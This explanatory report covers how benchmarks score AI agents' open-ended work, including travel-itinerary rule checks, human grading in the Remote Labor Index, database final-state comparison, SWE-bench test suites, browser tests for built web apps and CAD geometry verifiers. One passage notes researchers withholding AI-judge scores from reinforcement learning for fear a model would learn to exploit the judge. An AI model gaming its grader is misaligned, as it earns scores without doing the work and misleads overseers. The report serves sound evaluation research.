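# Scoring the Open-Ended Work of AI Agents with Automatic Validity Checks and Graded Judgement

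## Open-ended outputs and the kinds of criteria used to score them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to search the web or to write and run code, until it delivers a result. The result, or deliverable, may be a holiday itinerary, a floor plan, a 3D model of a ring or a short advertisement. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Scoring is simple when each task has an answer key, as arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions do. An itinerary has no answer key because many different plans for the same weekend would satisfy the same traveller. Outputs like this are called open-ended, and a benchmark has to accept all the good ones while rejecting the bad ones.

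The people who request such work also often don't specify what a good answer would be in a form that can be checked. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 300,000 requests that users sent to a travel-planning application in one month. In 39.3% of them the user gave only a destination and a length of stay, in 38.3% the user wrote a free-form request, and in the remaining 22.4% the user ticked boxes on a detailed list of constraints.

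### Why matching against a reference answer fails

When a task has no answer key, one option is to have a professional write a good plan and measure how closely the agent's plan resembles it. The strictest measure is exact matching, which gives no credit to a plan that differs from the reference by even one character, so practically every good plan fails.

Word-overlap scores are more lenient. They count how many of the reference's words appear in the agent's text. Suppose the twelve-word reference for the first day is "Morning at the tile museum, lunch at the fish market, evening free". One agent proposes "Sleep late, walk along the river, then dinner in a small tavern". This is a good plan, but it scores 8% because it shares only one word with the reference ("the"). Another agent copies the reference but changes "evening free" to "evening flight". It scores 92% because eleven of the twelve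 words match, even though its plan sends the travellers home on the first night.

More reference plans would help a little, since a plan could then resemble any of several good ones. They would not fix the problem, because an error that ruins a plan usually changes very little of the text (a digit in a price, the wrong weekday), while two good plans usually differ a lot.

### Three kinds of criteria in one request

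Benchmarks for open-ended work therefore score an output against criteria. A small example is the request "Plan three days in Lisbon for two people, for at most €600, relaxed, with good food." Its criteria fall into three kinds.

| Criterion | Kind | How to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan covers three days | Hard constraint | A program counts the days |
| Everything together costs at most €600 | Hard constraint | A program adds up the prices |
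| Each museum and restaurant is open at the planned hour | Hard constraint, unstated in the request | A program looks up the opening hours |
| The trip is relaxed | Semantic requirement | A reader interprets the plan; rules cover a part |
| The food is good | Semantic requirement | A reader interprets the plan; rules cover a part |
| The days hang together and offer some variety | Quality | A reader judges how well made the plan is |

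A hard constraint is a requirement that an output either meets or breaks. Unstated constraints matter as much as stated ones. *TravelPlanner* (2024), an early benchmark for this kind of task, uses the term "hard constraints" only for the user's own needs, such as the total budget, and has a separate group of "commonsense constraints" that any sensible planner would follow without being told. A program can check both kinds, so both are hard constraints for scoring.

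A verifier is a program that runs on the output and returns pass or fail. A plan is valid if it meets every hard constraint the benchmark checks. A valid plan can still be dull, and if the benchmark has no verifier for opening hours, it can send the couple to a closed museum.

Semantic requirements are what the request asks the output to contain, depict or say, when checking them means interpreting the output. Quality is how well made or pleasing the output is, apart from its validity and its match with the request. Both need a grader, which may be a person or an AI model. Researchers call an AI model in this role a judge. Either kind of grader can work from a rubric, a written list of criteria to mark one at a time, such as "no day starts before nine" or "at least one meal a day features a local dish".

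The type of criterion does not determine the type of grader. OpenAI's *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026), a guide for developers who test image models, similarly separates hard constraints, such as exact text and the number of objects, from perceptual quality, such as sharpness and realism. It recommends pass/fail tests for non-negotiable requirements and grades from 0 to 5 for the rest. Yet its sample code uses an AI judge even for the pass/fail questions. One of them is whether a picture shows a mobile checkout screen with all the sections the prompt required, which is much harder to check with a program than whether prices add up.

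### What happens when "relaxed" becomes a rule

Code can partly check some semantic requirements. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025), a benchmark that reuses TravelPlanner's data, expresses food preferences as counts, such as trying a given cuisine a set number of times if possible, or visiting restaurants at or above a minimum rating a set number of times. Qu and colleagues likewise score the density of the schedule. For one part of their benchmark, they also took requests that named only a destination and a length of stay, added preferences such as pacing from a fixed list, and scored how well the plan met them. They use rules for most such measures and an AI model for others, such as the diversity of the attractions.

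For the Lisbon trip, a programmer might require at most three activities a day, none before ten in the morning, and at least an hour free between them. These rules catch the worst plans and give the same result each time, but they make two kinds of mistakes. A false accept is a bad output that the verifier passes, such as a day with three hilltop sights in August heat, which satisfies every rule but leaves the couple exhausted. A false reject is a good output that the verifier fails, such as a day with a bakery, a park bench, a bookshop and a long dinner, which breaks the three-activity limit though few people would call it hectic. Tightening the limit to two activities a day would remove some false accepts but add false rejects. The rules are a proxy for how the day feels to the couple, which the programmer cannot measure directly.

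Verifiers of plain hard constraints make the same two mistakes for simpler reasons. A budget check that leaves out the city's tourist tax passes an over-budget plan that costs €610, and a restaurant check that requires an exact name match fails a valid plan because of a missing accent. Judges also make mistakes, for instance by accepting a plan as relaxed because it keeps using the word "leisurely".

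*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores travel itineraries with both an extensive set of rules and AI judges. The benchmark has eleven traveller profiles that differ in, for example, budget, mobility and preferred pace. Each profile has its own hidden rules, so the same itinerary can suit one traveller and fail another. Chen and colleagues concluded that "an otherwise valid plan may still feel tiring, rushed, or uncomfortable", so they also have an AI model play the traveller. It goes through the itinerary activity by activity, scoring points such as physical comfort and schedule comfort from 1 to 5 and giving a short reason for each score. Four models from different companies do this separately, and the benchmark uses the median score. Most of the 18 language models tested as planners tended to produce itineraries that were feasible on paper but exhausting and far from what the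 profile called for.

That finding depends on the simulated travellers, and an AI model predicts tiredness without experiencing it. People reviewed the models' reasons in 50 sampled cases covering 1,825 activities. Such a review can establish that the reasons are sensible, but only a real family could report whether the trip wore them out.

### Scoring by people alone

The alternative to rules is to ask people whether the work is good enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this for 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, input files and a professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

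A grader reads the brief, compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's, and picks one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would not accept the agent's work as the commissioned job, would accept it as equal to the professional's, or would consider it better. The majority verdict of independent graders stands. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent receives either favourable verdict. Because the professional's work sets the standard, flaws included, graders do not penalise the agent for omitting a minor component that the professional also omitted.

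Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) later found a similar problem in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave AI models the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and graded the results with the rubrics they would apply to employees. The two best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision. Hong (2026) describes a further round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, which included these two newer ones, met the employee standard. An average over rubric items can hide a single failure that would lead a client to refuse the whole job.

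When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best of the six agents tested, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the weakest had 0.8%. By mid-2026 the top score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest scores, which are 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, is dated 9 November 2026.

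Better models account for much of this rise, but probably not all of it. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project. For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50 per project, and $150 for Fable 5. It also gave each agent up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the money ran out.

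### The price of human grading, and what a program offers instead

Graders for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to reach a verdict, and each project needed two or three verdicts. Grading one agent on the 230 projects in the private test set would therefore take 87 to 131 hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, this would cost roughly $2,600 to $3,900, not counting the training or auditing of graders. In 2025, that was more than it cost to have an agent do the work. The benchmark also needs professional deliverables for comparison, and Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample. The researchers expect grading to get slower as agents improve, because graders can recognise bad work faster than work that is nearly good.

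Graders agreed on 94.4% of verdicts about whether the agent's work was acceptable, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle a close call, because almost all the work failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The better evidence for their accuracy is that the researchers audited every favourable verdict and, in a random sample of 50 projects, found no good work that the graders had wrongly failed.

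Graders agreed less on close calls. When they compared two agents' deliverables and could choose either one or a tie, agreement fell to 56.9%, against 33% for guessing, although they made opposite choices in just 5.9% of cases. Qu and colleagues found something similar when they showed pairs of itineraries to three travel experts each. Both plans in every pair had already passed the feasibility checks, so choosing between them was partly a matter of taste, and all three experts agreed on 59% of the pairs.

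Replacing the people with an AI judge has not yet solved the problem. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, and tuned it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human graders. On two newer models, its pass rates were 17.9% and 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human graders, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge can go wrong on work like one deliverable from GPT-5.5, which included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model itself was crude and untextured. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry.

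A verifier does a narrower job, but it always returns the same verdict on the same plan, provided that the data it checks against stay fixed. Chen and colleagues therefore froze their data, which include 7.2 million records of local transport and 309,000 rows of train data across 40 Chinese cities. No human grader could check an itinerary against all of that by hand. Speed matters even more in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at each task and is shifted towards the ones that score well. Qu and colleagues used their rules to score these attempts, but excluded the AI judge's scores from training for fear that the model would learn to exploit the judge.

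A verifier can also report exactly what went wrong, for example that the total was €655 when the limit was €600. Human graders give reasons too, and those in the Remote Labor Index wrote a justification for each verdict. Mazeika and colleagues used about 400 evaluations to identify the problems in the agents' deliverables. Corrupted files affected 17.6% of them, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had ordered 8 minutes. A short program could catch many of these faults. The most common problem, at 45.6%, was poor quality.

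## Checking plans, tool actions and programs by running code

Checking an itinerary, a change to a customer's booking or a piece of software is harder than detecting a corrupted file or a video that is too short. The agent has some freedom in how it arranges the result, but the verifier still has to find the parts it tests. Benchmark designers mostly apply rules to a structured plan, compare the records an agent leaves behind with the expected ones, or run a test suite on the agent's code.

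### Rules for a structured plan

*TravelPlanner* contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days covering one to three cities. The agent uses six tools to search a frozen database of about four million records, most of them flights, and then writes its plan in prose. GPT-4-Turbo extracts the plan's transport, meals, attractions and lodging into a fixed structure. Scripts then test this structure and return pass or fail for each constraint that applies.

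| Group | Constraint | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Within sandbox | Everything in the plan exists in the database |
| Commonsense | Complete information | No key part, such as a night's lodging, is missing |
| Commonsense | Within current city | Each day's activities are in that day's city |
| Commonsense | Reasonable city route | The changes of city make sense |
| Commonsense | Diverse restaurants | No restaurant appears twice |
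| Commonsense | Diverse attractions | No attraction appears twice |
| Commonsense | Non-conflicting transport | The trip does not mix, for example, flights with the traveller's own car |
| Commonsense | Minimum nights | Each stay is as long as the lodging demands |
| Hard | Budget | The total cost stays within the limit |
| Hard | Room rule | The lodging allows, for example, pets, smoking or young children |
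| Hard | Room type | The room is, for example, private or a whole apartment |
| Hard | Cuisine | The meals include the cuisines requested |
| Hard | Transport | The plan avoids flying or driving if the user asked for that |

*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines a constraint of this kind by its scope, which is the set of slots in the plan that it concerns, and its relation, which is the set of combinations that it allows. For the ban on repeated restaurants, the scope is every meal of the trip, and the relation contains every combination in which all the restaurants differ. For the budget, the scope is every item with a price.

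Two constraints that both span the whole trip can differ greatly in difficulty. When GPT-4-Turbo had all the necessary information and only had to plan, it never repeated an attraction, but it kept to the budget in only 25% to 37% of cases, depending on the difficulty of the request. A planner can avoid repeats by checking what the plan already contains, but to stay within the budget it has to leave enough money for days it has not planned yet.

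Choi and colleagues describe a plan by Gemini 2.5 Pro that breaks only the commonsense rules. It meets the user's explicit requests but suggests a restaurant in a different city and leaves out lunch on a day that begins with a 9 a.m. arrival.

Twenty graduate students also wrote a plan for each request, taking about 12 minutes per plan. The student's plan only had to pass the same tests as the agent's, which proves that the request has at least one solution. The scripts do not compare the two plans. The researchers then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because the original rule-of-thumb budgets might have been too generous.

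This design can misjudge a plan in several ways. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model extracts the details of the plan before any script checks them, so the score depends on that model too. If the model overlooks a dinner, a complete plan fails. The rules can also be wrong for a particular traveller. A couple who return to the same café for breakfast break the rule on diverse restaurants, and the researchers who wrote the commonsense rules acknowledge that the list reflects their own consensus. A real restaurant counts as invented if it is not among the 9,552 in the database. A plan with an impossible schedule can also pass, because none of the thirteen constraints covers opening hours or the time it takes to cross a city.

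Qi and colleagues designed their own benchmark, TREK, to remove some of these weaknesses. The agent has to return a structured itinerary, so no language model is used in scoring. The 212,530 records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars are synthetic, so the researchers could make prices, routes and facilities consistent with one another. The rules cover nine dimensions, including whether the traveller can get from one stop to the next in time. They also cover needs that the request leaves unstated. A fixed table lists the facilities needed by each of 13 types of traveller, such as elderly people or families with children, and a script compares this list with what the chosen places offer.

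Each of TREK's 800 tasks comes with a reference solution that scores full marks, and a panel of 15 people checked these solutions. This proves that the scorer accepts at least one answer to each task, but not that it accepts every good answer. For example, a family might be happy in a hotel that lacks one of the facilities in the table. Qi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that any gap between an agent's score and the maximum is due to the agent rather than an overly strict scorer.

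### The arithmetic of requiring everything

TravelPlanner reports a delivery rate, two kinds of pass rate for each group of constraints, and a final pass rate. In the formulas below, N is the number of requests, and m(p, c) is 1 if plan p meets constraint c and 0 otherwise. Σ is a sum, Π is a product, and c covers only the constraints that apply to the plan. The last two columns show GPT-4-Turbo's results on the 1,000 test requests, first when it had to search for information itself and then when it was given all the information it needed.

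| Measure | Formula | With search | Planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | plans delivered / N | 93.1% | 100% |
| Micro pass rate, commonsense | Σₚ Σ꜀ m(p, c) / number of constraints in all plans | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Macro pass rate, commonsense | Σₚ Π꜀ m(p, c) / N | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Micro pass rate, hard | the micro formula for hard constraints | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Macro pass rate, hard | the macro formula for hard constraints | 5.5% | 23.1% |
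| Final pass rate | the macro formula for both groups together | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans meet. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint. Each plan's score is the product of its constraint results, so a single zero makes the score zero. If one plan meets all ten constraints and another meets eight of ten, the micro pass rate is 90% and the macro pass rate is 50%.

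The gap between the micro and final pass rates grows with the number of constraints. Suppose a planner meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its micro pass rate is 95%, but if a request had all thirteen constraints, its final pass rate would be 0.95¹³, or about 51%. To reach a final pass rate of 90%, it would have to meet each constraint 99.2% of the time. Actual TravelPlanner requests have fewer constraints. An easy request has nine (the eight commonsense constraints and a budget), a medium one has ten, and a hard one has twelve. The same planner's final pass rates on these would be 63%, 60% and 54%.

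Real failures are not fully independent. Multiplying GPT-4-Turbo's eight commonsense pass rates in the planning-only setting predicts that about 12% of its plans would pass all eight checks. The actual figure was 15.2%, so its errors fell on the same plans slightly more often than they would by chance. On each request, some planners pass either all the commonsense checks or none. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, reran an earlier system, llm-rwplanning, which uses a constraint solver and returns a plan only if it meets all the commonsense constraints. It delivered plans for 90% of requests, and its micro and macro commonsense pass rates were also 90%.

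The two kinds of rate can move in opposite directions. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) added a step that revises a plan to fit its budget. The commonsense micro pass rate fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, but the final pass rate rose from 25% to 35%, so a developer who looked only at the micro rate would have rejected a change that produced more usable plans. The revisions probably added violations mostly to plans that already broke a commonsense constraint, because the share of plans that met every such constraint stayed at 35%.

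When a plan must meet every requirement, one difficult requirement can determine the result. Of the 15 agents Qi and colleagues tested, the best used GPT-5.6. It met the unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had any, but passed each of the other dimensions at least 86.7% of the time. It produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, compared with 6.6% for the median agent and 0% for the weakest.

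### TravelPlanner scores from 2024 to 2026

When TravelPlanner launched in February 2024, the best result with search was GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6%. A simple program that always aimed for the lowest cost met all the hard constraints in 31.8% of cases, more than any language model, but none of its plans also met the commonsense constraints.

Scores have since risen a lot. ATLAS, in which several agents propose a plan, check it and search again when no plan fits, reached 44.4% in September 2025. In March 2026, *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) reported 52.65% on the 1,000 test requests with a small model trained for the task. A month later, Yuan and colleagues reported 91.67% with search and 94.44% for planning only. Those last figures come from the 180 validation requests, so they are not directly comparable with test-set results. For ATLAS, Bui and colleagues cite a test-set score of only 35%.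 But HiMAP-Travel scored almost the same on both sets, so the choice of set probably does not explain the whole difference.

Much of the improvement comes from the structure developers have built around the models. Yuan and colleagues divide each request into transport, lodging, dining and attractions, plan these in parallel, and replan if the combined plan breaks a shared limit such as the budget. Bui and colleagues use a program that intercepts each choice and rejects it if it would exceed the budget or repeat a venue.

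Methods like these are legitimate, and a traveller benefits from a plan that stays within budget however it was produced, but they change what the score means. If the developers have written the commonsense rules into the system, as with the solver in llm-rwplanning, a pass shows that the system enforces those rules and reveals little about the model's own common sense.

### Comparing the final state of a database

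Many agents change records instead of writing a document. They cancel orders, move bookings and issue refunds. τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers, scores this work by the final state of the database. Its successor, tau2-bench, also uses final-state checks.

A customer with hotel bookings in Porto and Madrid might ask an agent to move the Porto stay back by one day. The verifier takes the original database, the database after the agent's run, and a list of the changes that a correct run would make. It applies those changes to a fresh copy of the original and compares the result with the agent's database. The agent passes if the two are identical and fails otherwise, for example if the Porto booking has the wrong date or the Madrid booking has disappeared.

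This leaves the agent free to choose its path. It can find the customer by name or booking number, ask any number of questions, and correct its own mistakes, and nobody has to anticipate these choices when writing the verifier. The verifier also catches damage that nobody thought to write a rule against, because any unexpected change makes the databases differ.

The designer has to fix the expected final state in advance. They can exclude fields where differences are trivial, such as the time at which the agent saved a booking or the wording of a note. Real choices are harder to handle. If the customer asks for the cheapest morning flight and two flights tie for the lowest fare, either booking is correct. If the airline's policy allows a refund either to a card or as a voucher and the customer has no preference, either refund is correct. An exact comparison with one expected database fails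 one of the two correct outcomes in each case.

The designer can remove the ambiguity by having the customer ask for the earlier flight. This makes the check reliable, but the benchmark no longer tests how an agent handles a free choice. Another solution is to list every acceptable final state. This works for two flights, but two flights, two forms of payment and three equally suitable seats already make twelve states. The designer can also replace the comparison with rules, for example that the customer has exactly one new booking, that the flight leaves in the morning and that no morning flight was cheaper. Such rules accept every correct choice, but they don't catch unforeseen damage unless the verifier also requires all other records to stay the same. A sensible combination applies rules to the fields where the agent had a choice and an exact comparison to everything else.

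Final-state checks also miss errors that don't change the database. An agent can tell the customer the wrong cancellation fee, read a stranger's booking or skip a required confirmation and still leave the correct records. The weakness is greatest when the right action is to refuse. If the airline's rules forbid the change the customer wants, the expected database is the original one, so an agent that crashes at the start passes the check.

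TREK addresses this last problem, although it scores plans rather than databases. In 267 of its 800 tasks, the trip is impossible because there is no route, a required place or service does not exist, or the budget is too small. To pass these tasks, the agent has to refuse and identify the kind of obstacle, so an empty answer receives no credit.

### Test suites for changes to existing code

Software developers have long written tests that run a program and check that it behaves as expected. SWE-bench uses such tests to score AI agents on real bugs from public projects. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had selected as clear and solvable. The tasks come from twelve popular Python projects.

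For each task, the agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the human developer's solution or the tests the developer added or changed. The agent produces a patch, a set of edits to the code. The verifier applies the patch and runs two groups of tests.

| Group of tests | Result before the patch | Result required after it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
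| Fail-to-pass | Fail | Pass | A patch that leaves the bug in place |
| Pass-to-pass | Pass | Pass | A patch that breaks something else |

The agent succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. Both groups are needed because an empty patch passes all the pass-to-pass tests, and a patch that repairs one function by disabling another can pass the fail-to-pass tests. The agent's code does not have to resemble the human developer's, as long as the program behaves as the tests require.

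False accepts happen because the tests cover only part of the program. SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the human developer changed. Brand and Denain cite researchers who ran the projects' complete test suites and found that some of the models' patches had broken other features. Even a complete suite leaves some behaviour untested and does not measure whether the code is readable, so project maintainers may still reject patches that pass.

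False rejects arise when the tests require something that the user's report did not mention. One report in the benchmark suggests a particular type of warning, but the human developer chose a different solution. Another describes a fault with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. A patch that fixes only the hours would fail, though a careful programmer might well fix both. Brand and Denain counted this second task as flawed, but they were deliberately strict.

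To estimate how common such problems are, they found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems at the time had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 to be invalid. If the same share of all 85 tasks is invalid, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. If the tasks that only one or two systems had solved are also faulty at that rate, the total is 10%. The estimate dates from June 2025, before the audits of 2026, and it is based on tasks that systems failed, so it is little help in judging how often tests pass bad patches.

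The need for tests also determines which tasks enter the benchmark. SWE-bench includes only fixes whose human authors also changed the project's tests, which favours small and isolated bugs. The annotators also removed tasks with unclear descriptions. They estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could complete 91% of the remaining tasks in under an hour. Brand and Denain note that real engineers often face vaguer requests and have to design new features. Such work is more open-ended and harder to write tests for in advance.

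### Applications with an interface that the tests have never seen

Tests for a bug fix rely on the existing code and can call a function that already exists, such as `parse_duration`, by name. When an agent builds an application from scratch, it chooses the function names, page addresses and button labels, so whoever writes the tests doesn't know them beforehand.

This problem arose in Agents on Rails, a benchmark that compares models at building web applications with the software framework Ruby on Rails. The benchmark began with small tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026) describes the benchmark's hidden tests as checking "behavior, not implementation", so an improvised fix passes just as a conventional one does. Dementyev and Turner (2026), in *The Agents on Rails Files*, explain that such tests were possible in the first two stages because the instructions specified the names and behaviour that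 the tests could rely on. The third stage includes complete applications, for which the agent receives only a description of the product. The tests have to operate these applications from outside, through a web browser or, where the instructions define an interface for other programs, through direct web requests.

An agent might be asked to build an application for a village library, in which members register, borrow books and see which books are out. The instructions could state that a request for a new loan goes to the address `/loans` with a member number and a book number. The test sends such a request, then retrieves the book's record and checks that the book is marked as borrowed. This is fast and precise, and the agent knows exactly what will be tested.

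However, the contract restricts more than the choice of addresses. Because it defines a loan as one member and one book, it rules out a design in which a member borrows five books in a single loan. The benchmark also starts to measure whether an application follows the specification, since an excellent application that uses `/borrowings` instead of the specified address fails every test that involves a loan. And because the requests bypass the visible pages, an application can pass even if its "Borrow" button does nothing.

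A browser test comes closer to what a library member does. It opens the home page, looks for a way to register, fills in the form, finds a book and tries to borrow it. The agent can organise the code as it likes and even use a different programming language. Dementyev and Turner ran the same checks on applications written in Rust rather than built with Rails.

The test still has to recognise the right button, which might be labelled "Borrow", "Check out" or "Take home", or show only a picture of a book with an arrow. Whoever writes the test can list likely words, but the list will reflect what they expect an application to look like. A basket, a confirmation window or a design in which members drag books onto a shelf may make the script fail, even though a person would understand it at once. Browser tests therefore favour conventional interfaces. Unlike a written contract, which restricts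 the agent's choices openly, they can penalise an agent for breaking conventions it did not know mattered.

A more tolerant test can pass an application that doesn't work. If the script accepts the word "borrowed" anywhere on the page as proof of a loan, a menu item called "Borrowed books" is enough to pass. A partial contract, in which the instructions prescribe the labels of a few essential buttons and fields and leave the layout, the sequence of pages and the code to the agent, is often a better compromise. It suits benchmarks that measure whether the application works, but is less suitable for measuring interface design, because choosing clear labels is part of that skill.

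Test authors can find some of these faults before they run any agent. The tests should still pass if they rename a button or move a form in a working application, but should fail if they disconnect the button from the database. Dementyev and Turner's techniques include "UI mutation testing", which means deliberately altering a user interface to see how the test results change.

The longer tasks in Agents on Rails make reliable tests even more important. Each task has several steps, and at each step a new session continues from the previous session's work. If an unusual label prevents a test from finding the registration form from the first step, the test also cannot reach the features that the agent added in the third, so one label can look like a series of failures.

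An AI model that operates the browser can handle more varied interfaces than a fixed script, since it can work out, for example, that a picture of a book with an arrow means "borrow". But if it reports that borrowing is impossible, the fault may lie in the application or in the model's navigation, and a second run may end differently. The designer can reduce the effect of the model's errors by having it do only the clicking while a program checks the outcome, for example by logging in as a second member and confirming that the book is no longer available.

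## Checking designed objects with geometry and simulation

An agent that designs a bracket or a chair usually delivers a program or a list of parts. The verifier has to test the object this text describes, so it builds the object in software and then measures it.

### From a program to a solid

Engineers draw parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software, and some CAD tools also accept instructions as code. AI models often use CadQuery, a Python library. For a request such as "a square plate, 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a 20 mm hole through it", the program draws a square, extrudes it to a thickness of 10 mm and cuts the hole. A geometry kernel, the part of the software that does the calculations, carries out these steps and returns a boundary representation, which lists the faces, edges and corners that enclose the solid. The plate has seven faces, six flat ones and the cylindrical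 wall of the hole. A verifier can read exact measurements, such as the diameter of the hole, from the boundary representation.

An agent can submit an object made of several pieces as a parts list. For a LEGO model, each line gives a part number, colour, position and rotation, and the software looks up the part's shape in a library. If a part is supposed to move, the agent must also declare a joint and specify its type, axis and range of motion.

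| Test | How a program decides it | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the design run? | It executes the code, with a time limit | A command that does not exist |
| Is the solid closed? | It checks that the faces enclose a volume without gaps | A box with a missing side |
| Do parts overlap? | It computes the volume that two parts share | A table leg that passes through a drawer |
| Are the parts connected? | It follows joints and attachments from part to part | A lampshade that floats above its stand |
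| Does the object stay up? | It compares the centre of mass with the area that the base covers | A tall lamp that tips over |
| Do the joints move? | It moves each joint through its range and looks for collisions | A door that hits its own frame |

These tests need tolerances. LEGO bricks fit together so tightly that a naive test finds overlaps in a good model, so *BrickWright* (Pun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each brick's surface by 0.1 mm before testing for collisions. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of objects and is more lenient. It counts an overlap as a collision only if it exceeds both 1 cm³ and 10% of the smaller part's volume, or 25% if a joint connects the two parts. This prevents false rejects caused by rounding, but two 1×1 LEGO bricks could occupy exactly the same space and still pass, because each has a volume of only about 0.6 cm³.

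### Similarity to a reference shape

Researchers have more often scored CAD models by how closely they resemble a reference. The survey *Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (2025) lists many papers that report Chamfer distance, volume overlap and the share of invalid outputs.

To calculate the Chamfer distance, a program samples points on both surfaces and finds the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface. It then averages the squares of these distances separately for each direction. Suppose the reference has points at 0, 10 and 20 mm along a line, and the output has points at 0, 10 and 23 mm. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0, 0 and 3 mm in both directions, so the mean squared distance is 3 mm² each way. Some researchers add the two means and would report 6 mm², while others average them and would report 3 mm².

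Such choices make it risky to compare Chamfer distances across papers. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) uses two versions, one in square millimetres and one that follows another system's convention and multiplies the result by 1,000, and never compares them. Some researchers also rescale all shapes to the same size first. Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026) don't do this in *CADSmith*, because rescaling would give a 10 mm box and a 100 mm box the same score.

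Volume overlap, also called intersection over union, is the volume inside both shapes divided by the volume inside at least one. Suppose the reference plate has its hole in the centre. One agent puts the hole near a corner, which the request allows, and another forgets the hole. All three plates are equally thick, so we can compare areas instead of volumes. The full square covers 10,000 mm² and the hole removes 314 mm².

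| Output | Area in both shapes | Area in at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole near a corner | 9,372 mm² | 10,000 mm² | 93.7% |
| No hole | 9,686 mm² | 10,000 mm² | 96.9% |

The faulty plate gets the better score. Chamfer distance also ranks it higher, because the plate without a hole differs from the reference in only one place, while the plate with the moved hole differs in two. As with reference itineraries, an agent loses points for departing from the reference even where the request left the choice open.

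A reference works better when the request leaves little open. Barkley and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that give dimensions in millimetres, orientations and the positions of holes, so a correct answer has to be close to their reference. Even then, a similarity threshold can give a different verdict from human judges. In *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025), two PhD students with CAD experience judged from rendered pictures whether each of 180 pairs of outputs and references showed the same design. The researchers compared the students' verdicts with those of a vision model and a geometric rule based on how many surface points of each shape lie close to the other. In 27 pairs, the students agreed with each other but the two automatic methods gave different verdicts, and the students' verdict matched the vision model's in 23 of them. Small errors in size can be hard to see in pictures, so this result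 is about visual resemblance and gives little evidence about whether a part would fit.

### Tests derived from the request

Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) test directly whether a CAD model has the properties stated in the request, in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*. For the plate, the tests might require a single solid of the right width and thickness, with one cylindrical face 20 mm in diameter that runs right through it. They would accept a hole in the centre or near a corner, because the request doesn't specify its position, and would reject the plate without a hole.

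Their benchmark, CADTestBench, is based on 200 existing CAD programs. Each comes with an abstract prompt that describes the object in general terms and a detailed one that adds constraints such as exact dimensions. The benchmark has 5,937 tests, or about 15 per prompt. AI models wrote them in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 made faulty versions of the reference program, each of which breaks a requirement in the prompt. Software engineers call these mutants. One might have a hole that is off-centre or stops halfway through.
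2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests from the prompt alone, without seeing the reference program.
3. A script ran the tests on the reference, on the mutants, and on moved, rotated and rescaled copies of both. Every test should pass the reference, and at least one should fail each mutant.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised the tests using the error messages, for up to four rounds. The researchers then discarded any test that still failed the reference.

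The finished tests caught 73.0% of mutants not used in the revisions for abstract prompts and 78.7% for detailed ones, up from 55.2% and 64.1% before revision. More than a fifth of these deliberately faulty designs still passed every test.

The benchmark reports a pass rate, which is the share of designs that pass all their tests, and a requirement score, which is the share of a prompt's requirements that a design meets. Programs that crash count as failures. Text2CAD, a model trained to produce CAD models, almost never crashed, but it passed all the tests on only 2.5% of detailed prompts and 8.5% of abstract ones. The best system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and passed on 62.5% of detailed prompts and 81.0% of abstract ones.

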